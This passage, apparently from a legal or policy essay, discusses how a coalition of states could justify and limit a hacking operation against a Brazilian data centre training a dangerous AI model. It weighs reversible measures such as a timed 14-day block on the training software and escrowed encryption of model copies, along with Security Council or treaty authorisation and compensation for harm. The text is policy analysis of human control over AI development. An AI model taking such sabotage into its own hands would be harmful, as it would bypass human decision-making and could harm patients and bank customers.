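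The hackers could also make the effects reversible. The law of countermeasures favours measures that let the target resume normal activity later. The hackers could block the training software for 14 days instead of cutting the cooling, and have the block end automatically. They could also encrypt the saved copies of the model and give the key to a neutral country, which would return it if inspectors found no danger. They would need to test their tools carefully, because software designed to have reversible effects could still do harm if it spread to other data centres.

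Prior authorisation should come from the Security Council if possible. If a veto prevented that, the treaty's members could require approval from a large majority and an independent judge, and set an expiry date for the permission. Their approval would not bind Brazil, but it would make it harder for one frightened or self-interested government to act alone. In *“Hacking Back” by States*, Lahmann considers special emergency rules for cyberspace so that governments need not improvise with the plea of necessity each time.

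Finally, the coalition could set aside money for compensation before the operation. Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, the state may still have to pay for the damage it caused. At $2 per chip-hour, two weeks without 2,900 H100s would cost about $1.9 million in lost rent, a small sum for a government. Compensating patients and bank customers for harm could cost far more. Those people should be able to claim without proving which agency carried out the attack, so the coalition would have to admit responsibility rather than keep its role secret.
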